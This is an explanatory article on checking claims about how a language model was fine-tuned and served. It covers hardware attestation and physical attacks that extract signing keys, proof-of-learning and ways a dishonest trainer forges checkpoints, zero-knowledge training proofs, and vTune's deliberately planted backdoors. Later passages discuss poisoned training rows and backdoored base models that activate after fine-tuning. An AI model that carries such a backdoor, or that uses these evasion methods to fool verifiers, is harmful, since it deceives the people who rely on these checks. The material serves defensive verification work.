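| Source of the information | Usually the publisher's description | Platform that ran the job |

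A signature on a bill of materials wouldn't change where its information came from, so it would add little trustworthiness to the lists that Erfan and colleagues generated from model pages.

The two documents can be used together, as Tan and colleagues do with in-toto attestations for the training claims and a CycloneDX bill of materials for the release claims. If both identify the model by the same digest, a hospital lawyer can look up the licence in the bill of materials while an engineer checks the training data in the attestation. The platform could also copy the base model, datasets and settings from the attestation into the bill of materials, so nobody has to retype them.

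### Records of confidential data

A full record would help outsiders most if they could read all of it, but the hospital can't publish its patients' notes, and other companies may want to hide their hyperparameters or the names of their data suppliers. The usual solution is to publish digests and keep the contents private.

A plain digest doesn't always hide what is behind it. Suppose a row contains a standard sentence and an eight-digit patient number, and someone has obtained the row's digest as part of a Merkle proof. They can hash the sentence with each of the 100 million possible numbers until one matches. At 10 million hashes per second, this takes ten seconds. The hospital can prevent such guessing by adding a long random value, called a salt, to each row before hashing it:

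ℓᵢ = H(leaf ‖ i ‖ saltᵢ ‖ mᵢ)

The hospital reveals a row's salt only when it needs to prove something about that row. If a patient asks for a note to be deleted, the hospital can delete the note's salt as well. The published root stays the same, but nobody can use it to test guesses about the note any more.

A cryptographic commitment is binding if its author can't later change the committed value, and hiding if others can't learn the value from it. *ZKPROV* (2025) uses commitments with both properties to document a language model's training data and discusses healthcare records as an example. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a related system, ZkAudit. The provider commits to the dataset and weights and proves that the weights came from training on that dataset. Auditors can later ask questions about the hidden data and receive answers with a proof.

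Without such proofs, the hospital could keep two versions of its record. The public version would contain the output digest, the base model, the dataset root and the signatures. An auditor under a confidentiality agreement would also see the rows, the cleaning script and the full configuration, and could check that they match the public digests.

Another hospital that wanted to use the model would see only the public version. It could check that the training data was the dataset the first hospital's data manager had approved, and it could download the public question set and inspect it for poisoned rows. It couldn't inspect the confidential data, so it would depend on the first hospital's review of that part.

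## How the claims in an attestation could be checked

Suppose the cloud company's record for the clinical model lists the right base, dataset and settings, but an employee trained for one pass instead of three to save money. The signature on the record is still valid, because it shows only who made the claims. In *verifiable ai inference*, the blogger vrypan (2026) considers a trusted authority's signature on a model's output enough for many uses, since people already trust software publishers' signatures.

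A hospital can check the company's claims by using hardware that measures the software, repeating the training, requiring a mathematical proof, or planting marked examples in its own data.

### Hardware that measures the software

The Atlas prototype relied on Intel TDX, a trusted execution environment in which the job runs in a virtual machine. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory to shut out even the cloud company's administrators. As the virtual machine starts, the system hashes each piece of software and adds the result to a running value:

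r_new = H(r_old ‖ H(component))

Changing one component changes the final value r, which the hospital compares with the value for the software it has reviewed. The hardware then issues a signed report:

q = Sign(k, r ‖ d)

The hardware protects the key k, Intel certifies it, and the software inside the virtual machine can fill the short field d.

Without the field d, the report would show only that the approved software started somewhere at some time, so an attacker could take a genuine report from one machine and attach it to a job on another. Secret Network Foundation's *Verification by Default* (2026) describes a hosting service that fills d with the fingerprint of the virtual machine's TLS certificate, which secures its network connections. A customer can then confirm that the connection ends inside the machine that issued the report.

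The hospital could send a fresh random number at the start of a fine-tuning run. The software would create a key pair in protected memory and put a hash of the random number and the public key into d. At the end of the run, the software would sign the training record with the private key, which ties the record to this particular start of the approved software.

The measurement doesn't automatically cover files that the software reads later. An approved script could train on the wrong dataset and still match the expected measurement, so the software also has to hash the base checkpoint, data and configuration, as Atlas does.

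Most of the training takes place on the graphics processor, so the hospital needs protection there too. The cloud company Corvex (2026) uses NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell processors, which can encrypt their memory so that the host machine can't read it. The verifier has to check a separate report from the graphics processor and confirm that both reports concern the same job. The hospital's LoRA job fits on one graphics processor, but larger jobs that use several also need protection for the traffic between them. CoreWeave, another cloud company, plans to extend NVIDIA's protection to those connections on hardware due in late 2026.

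Akgül and colleagues measured only 3–6% extra running time when they ran part of their training software in a trusted execution environment, and Atlas added less than 8%. The hospital still has to trust the chip maker and whoever reviewed the software. If the reviewer approved a library with malicious code, the measurement will still match the approved value.

### Protocol tests and physical attacks

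In September 2026 OPAQUE, a company that runs AI in such protected environments, released an open standard called the Weight Custody Manifest (WCM). It lets a model's builder decide which machines may decrypt the weights. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* describes the exchange:

1. The protected job asks a key broker, the service that can release the decryption key, for a random value that works only once.
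2. The processor, and the graphics processor if required, issues a report that ties this value to the running software and to a key for the reply.
3. The broker checks the signatures and certificates, whether anyone has revoked them, and whether the report is fresh.
4. If everything matches, the broker encrypts the decryption key so that only this job can read it.

WCM protects a model from the customer who runs it and doesn't document training, but the hospital's verifier would have to make most of the same checks.

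OPAQUE published 91 tests with the standard. They check the protocol's logic using made-up certificates and skip the cryptographic verification of graphics processors. The public demonstration runs the broker and the job in one ordinary Python program with a placeholder key. Passing all 91 tests shows that a developer's code handles the test messages correctly, but shows nothing about the server that will run the job.

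Testing the hardware requires a separate run on the actual machine. OPAQUE says it completed the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel servers in two commercial clouds. Those runs show that the protocol can work with real reports, but not that the hardware can resist an attacker with physical access.

Academic teams published three such attacks in autumn 2025, named Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail. Each places a small circuit board between the processor and a memory module. Battering RAM needed about $50 of hardware, and the other two less than $1,000. In WireTap and TEE.fail, an attacker records the memory traffic and can work out secrets from repetitions, because the encryption always turns the same value at the same address into the same scrambled value.

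The TEE.fail team extracted keys that sign reports for Intel TDX. Anyone with such a key can sign a report about software that never ran in a protected environment. The team showed that this also undermines the protection of NVIDIA's graphics processors, because a verifier also relies on the main processor's report. As Help Net Security notes, a verifier can't tell from a valid signature whether the key was authorised or extracted by an attacker. The chip maker can revoke a stolen key, but only after someone discovers the theft.

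An intruder who can reach the server only over the network can't install a circuit board, but a technician in the data centre can, and so can the cloud company whose claims the hospital wanted to check. Hardware attestation is therefore strong evidence that a remote attacker hasn't tampered with the server, but weaker evidence that the operator hasn't.

### Repeating the training

A verifier can also repeat the job and compare the results. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs Through Backdooring* (Zhang, Pal and colleagues, 2024) summarises a well-known version of this idea, proof-of-learning, which Jia and colleagues proposed in 2021. The trainer saves checkpoints at intervals and records, for each one, the exact data, digests of that data and the settings. The verifier loads one checkpoint, repeats the steps up to the next and compares the resulting weights with the saved ones.

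Honest runs can differ slightly because computers round numbers, which can make a sum depend on the order of addition. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds from left to right, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000 twice and ends with 1,000. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. A graphics processor adds thousands of numbers in parallel, and the order can vary between processor models and sometimes between runs. Small differences then carry over into every later update.

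Proof-of-learning therefore accepts a recorded checkpoint W if it is close enough to the recomputed one, W̃:

‖W − W̃‖ ≤ δ

Choosing δ is difficult. If it is too small, honest trainers fail the check, and if it is too large, dishonest ones pass.

A forger can exploit the tolerance by inventing a series of checkpoints very close together. If two neighbouring checkpoints are less than δ/2 apart, and the claimed training step changes the weights by less than δ/2, the check will always pass, even though nobody trained the model this way. Zhang and colleagues cite practical attacks on the tolerance by two groups, one of which included the original authors. Fixing the dataset, its order and the settings in advance would make forgery harder, because the forger could no longer choose data that produces tiny updates.

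Small deviations can also add up, because the verifier starts each check from the recorded checkpoint and allows a new error of up to δ each time. Over the hospital's 25 stretches of up to 100 steps, a cheating trainer could move the weights roughly 25δ away from the result of honest training.

Checking only some of the stretches saves money but can miss tampering. If the hospital picks five of the 25 at random, it has a 20% chance of checking any particular one. A full stretch covers 1,600 examples, and Souly and colleagues planted backdoors with 50–90 poisoned rows in datasets of 1,000, so an attacker might need to tamper with only one stretch. The hospital should always check the last stretch, since no clean training follows it, and should choose the others only after the company has committed to digests of all checkpoints.

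*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) describes a way to get exact agreement. The trainer and an auditor both run the job and store digests of the weights in a Merkle tree. If the roots differ, a binary search finds the first step where the runs differ. For the hospital's 2,475 steps, this takes about 12 comparisons, and a referee then repeats only that step to decide who is right.

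To make the two runs agree, both sides calculate at higher precision than they need and round the intermediate results. This removes most differences, but the two runs can still round a value differently if it is near a rounding boundary. For example, 0.12349999 rounds to 0.123, and 0.12350001 to 0.124. The trainer therefore records which way it rounded each borderline value, and the auditor rounds the same way. The method reproduced training exactly on three types of NVIDIA processor, with models of up to 117 million parameters, about one-sixtieth the size of the hospital's model.

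Repeating the whole run roughly doubles the computing cost and requires access to the training data. The hospital has the data and could rent processors from a different cloud company, so a false record would stay hidden only if both companies were dishonest. Another hospital that wants to use the finished model can't repeat the run because it isn't allowed to see the patients' notes.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of fine-tuning

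A zero-knowledge proof would let that other hospital check the calculation without seeing the notes. The trainer, or prover, supplies the proof along with the model.

Such proofs are practical only because checking a calculation can take much less work than doing it. Suppose a prover claims that C is the product of two matrices A and B, each 4,096 by 4,096. Recomputing the product directly takes about 69 billion multiplications. The verifier can instead choose a random vector v and check whether

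A(Bv) = Cv

This takes about 50 million multiplications. If the prover got C wrong, the check will almost certainly fail, provided v comes from a large enough set. Proof systems use related checks for whole programs and add cryptography that hides the private numbers and stops the prover from choosing the random values.

Akgül and colleagues applied this approach to LoRA in October 2025. Before training starts, the trainer publishes digests of the base model and settings, and a Merkle root of the dataset. For each training step, the trainer proves that the batch came from this dataset, that the loss and gradient follow the declared method, and that the optimiser updated the adapter correctly. The system combines the proofs for all steps into one. Checking this proof confirms that the declared procedure turns the published base into the finished weights, within fixed error limits.

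Proof systems work with whole numbers, so the software scales and rounds every value. With 14 binary digits after the point, it stores 0.3 as 4,915, since 0.3 × 2¹⁴ is 4,915.2. It also replaces some functions with approximations. The proof allows for the resulting errors, and as in proof-of-learning, a looser tolerance gives a weaker guarantee. The fine-tuned models had 2–3% higher perplexity (a measure of error in predicting text) than ordinary ones.

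Akgül and colleagues tested the system by changing the learning rate and an optimiser constant during training, and the proof failed each time. They measured proving time on a server with up to four graphics processors.

| LoRA rank | Text length in tokens | Proving time per training step |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2,048 | 12.2 seconds |
| 8 | 2,048 | 16.8 seconds |
| 16 | 2,048 | 31.2 seconds |
| 8 | 4,096 | 40.0 seconds |

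The final proof for rank 8 was 4.1 MB, and a laptop could check it in 0.18 seconds. At 31.2 seconds per step, proving the hospital's run would take about 21 hours, which would be acceptable for a model that stays in service for a year.

It isn't clear that these times apply to a model of the hospital's size, because Akgül and colleagues don't name their base model or give its number of parameters. An earlier system that Zhang and colleagues cite took 15 minutes per step for an image model with only about 10 million parameters.

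A comparison with FlashProve, Anthropic's system for proving a language model's replies, also suggests caution. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that FlashProve processes 110 tokens per second on one H100, with a model that activates about 17 billion parameters per token. Akgül and colleagues' standard batch contains 64 texts of 2,048 tokens. At FlashProve's rate, adjusted for a 7-billion-parameter model, four H100s would need about two minutes to prove only that the model had processed this batch. Proving a training step would also require proving the gradients and updates.

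The comparison is rough because the two systems work differently, but a time of 16.8 seconds would be much easier to explain if the model were far smaller than the hospital's. Until another team reproduces the result on a named model, it is better evidence for the proof's design than for its speed. The study also covers LoRA much better than full fine-tuning, which Akgül and colleagues say still takes a lot of computation to prove.

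### Marked examples in the customer's data

Zhang and colleagues wanted only to let customers of a fine-tuning service check whether it had trained on their data at all, since a dishonest provider could return the base model unchanged. Their method, vTune, plants a harmless backdoor.

The customer uses language models to write a trigger phrase and a reply phrase that fit the subject but are very unlikely to occur by chance. The customer then copies about 0.5% of the examples (66 of the hospital's 13,200), adds the trigger to the end of each copied question and the reply phrase to the start of each copied answer, and mixes the copies into the dataset. After training, the customer sends the model some of the marked questions (ten were enough in the experiments) and counts how many answers start with the reply phrase.

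The tests covered seven datasets and three open models with 2 to 13 billion parameters. In the detailed results for two of the models, most marked questions produced the reply phrase, including all those in a medical dataset. The lowest rate was 36%, on Japanese news summaries. Two OpenAI models, fine-tuned through the company's public service, produced the phrase every time. Performance on the main tasks changed little, and the provider's work increased by only about 1%.

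To calculate how likely a cheating provider is to pass, Zhang and colleagues use the binomial distribution:

p = P(X ≥ rN), with X ~ Binomial(N, p₁)

Here N is the number of marked questions, r the share that must succeed and p₁ the chance of guessing the reply phrase. The published values of p are around 10⁻⁴⁰. The formula treats each question as an independent guess, but all the questions share the same reply phrase. A provider who guesses that phrase correctly will pass on every question, so the chance of cheating this way is p₁. For the recipe dataset, the published p of 1.85 × 10⁻⁴⁵ implies a p₁ of about one in 16 billion, which is still convincing but much less extreme.

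A provider has a better chance of passing if it trains on only part of the data. Zhang and colleagues calculate that, with 50 marked examples among 10,000 and a pass mark of half, the provider would need to train on about 51% of the data for an even chance. This assumes that the model learns to answer only the marked questions it has seen. But in their experiments, five marked examples in a dataset of 1,000 were enough for the model to give the reply phrase every time. A provider that trained on a random tenth of the 10,000 examples would have about a 57% chance of including at least five marked ones, and could then pass the whole test.

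The provider might also find the marked examples and train only on those. GPT-4o found them in just one of 11 tests, when they made up a tenth of a small dataset. Searching for repeated phrases worked better in some cases. With ten-word phrases, the provider needed only 0.5% of the recipe or question-answering data to find a marked example. Zhang and colleagues argue that the provider wouldn't know which phrase length to use, but it could try several.

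A passed vTune test is therefore good evidence that the provider used some of the customer's data. It doesn't show that the provider used all of it, ran the promised number of passes or left out other examples. A failed test doesn't prove fraud either, because a model trained as promised may not learn the phrase.

### Choosing between the methods

| Method | What it can show | What the verifier relies on | Extra cost | Main weakness |
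|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware attestation | Which software started, and which files that software recorded | Chip maker, software review and physical security | About 3–8% more time in the reported tests | Extracted keys and approved but malicious code |
| Repeating the run | That the recorded inputs lead to the recorded weights | A trustworthy second computer and access to the data | Up to the cost of the original run | Rounding tolerance and unchecked stretches |
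| Zero-knowledge proof | That every update followed the declared method | The proof system and its software | 12–40 seconds per step as reported, for a model of unknown size | Unconfirmed cost for large models |
| vTune | That the provider trained on some of the customer's data | Marked examples that the provider can't find | About 1% more training and a few questions | No evidence about the rest of the run |

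The best way to check an attestation depends on how much the provider lets the customer see. If a hosted service keeps the weights and settings secret, vTune may be the only test available. The hospital rents a machine and has its own data, so it could combine hardware attestation with rerunning selected stretches of the training on another company's processors. An attacker who had extracted a hardware key could not then use the key alone to hide tampering in the stretches the hospital reruns.

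A common format would make such evidence easier to use. In August, OPAQUE (2026) announced TRACE, a hardware-backed record of what software ran and which policies the system enforced. TRACE builds on existing standards, including SLSA, so a verifier could in principle read reports from different clouds in the same way, though this wouldn't make the underlying hardware more trustworthy.

### Poison and inherited backdoors under a perfect proof

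Even a perfect proof of training shows only that the finished model came from the inputs the trainer committed to. If the dataset contains 50 poisoned rows, the proof confirms that the job trained on them as declared. A zero-knowledge proof also hides the rows, so an outsider can't check them for poison.

Akgül and colleagues' system can enforce limits on the data, such as a maximum of 5% medical examples per pass. But it has to rely on labels someone attached to the examples, and an example with a false dose has the same "medical" label as one with the correct dose.

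A proof can also be valid when the base model has a backdoor. If the hospital had started from ProjectDiscovery's backdoored copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which Help Net Security described, the proof would correctly show that the clinical model descends from that copy. If the base was designed to misbehave only after fine-tuning, the proof would certify the fine-tuning steps that activated the backdoor.

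Extending the proof to pretraining would only partly help. *zero knowledge verification frontier ai training* proposes proving randomly selected parts of a pretraining run, because every fine-tuned model depends on that run. Such proofs could show that a publisher trained its model as claimed, but someone would still have to check the pretraining data for poison.

A proof rules out some attacks that a signed record can't. The malicious model code that Li and colleagues tested adds a hidden term to the training loss, so its updates wouldn't match the declared method and the proof would fail. A memory fault that changed the weights during the run would also make the proof fail. Hardware attestation doesn't protect against malicious model code in an approved software image, because it identifies the program without checking what the program calculates.

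### Proofs about a model's replies

A proof of training shows where the weights came from. If another company runs the model, users may also want to know whether a particular reply came from those weights. FlashProve, a research prototype that Anthropic released on 2 November 2026, addresses this question. Anthropic built it with researchers at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare.

The provider first publishes a cryptographic commitment to the model's weights. For each request, the provider generates a proof that the model with those weights produced the reply, and the user checks the proof without seeing the weights. The prototype uses Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters but activates only about 17 billion for each token.

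According to Help Net Security, preparing the commitment takes 39 minutes and is needed only once per model. A proof for a request of 1,024 tokens is almost 19 MB, and a computer without a graphics processor can check it in about 20 seconds. Generating the proof takes roughly 72 times the processor time of ordinary use, and 94 times under the heaviest load. This is still far below the general estimate in Computer Architecture Today, which is that generating one common type of proof takes 100,000 to a million times as much computation as running the program itself.

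The proof applies to a version of Llama that uses whole-number arithmetic. Ticong, in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, reports a test in which none of 192 replies from the ordinary version matched the whole-number model's top-ranked token at every position. A mismatch alone therefore wouldn't show that the provider had substituted another model. The provider would have to serve the whole-number version or accept a looser check that gives weaker assurance.

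Anthropic's team used Lean, a program for checking mathematical proofs, to verify the protocol's security. According to Help Net Security, the team doesn't guarantee that the published paper, the Lean version and the running code all match, so people still have to compare them by hand. Clubic's *Anthropic développe un système pour prouver l’identité des modèles d’IA* adds that the system supports only certain kinds of model and may leak some information. Anthropic has no current plans to use the system in its own services, according to The AZB's *Anthropic Develops FlashProve to Verify the Identity of AI Models*.

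Other checks on replies need less computation. *TOPLOC* computes compact hashes of the model's internal values as it processes text, and allows for small rounding differences between processors. In its tests, it detected every change to the model, the prompt or the numerical precision and raised no false alarms. The verifier needs the model's weights to recompute these values, so the method doesn't suit customers of a model whose weights are secret.

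None of these checks shows whether a reply is safe or correct. If the clinical model has a backdoor that makes it leave a patient's allergies out of a summary when the trigger is present, FlashProve could still produce a valid proof for that summary, because the committed model generated it.

To trace a summary back to the training data, a verifier would need a training proof, a reply proof and a reliable link between them. The training proof ends with a digest of the fine-tuned weights, and the reply proof starts from a commitment to the weights in use. If the hospital quantizes the model after fine-tuning, it also has to prove that step or let the verifier repeat it.
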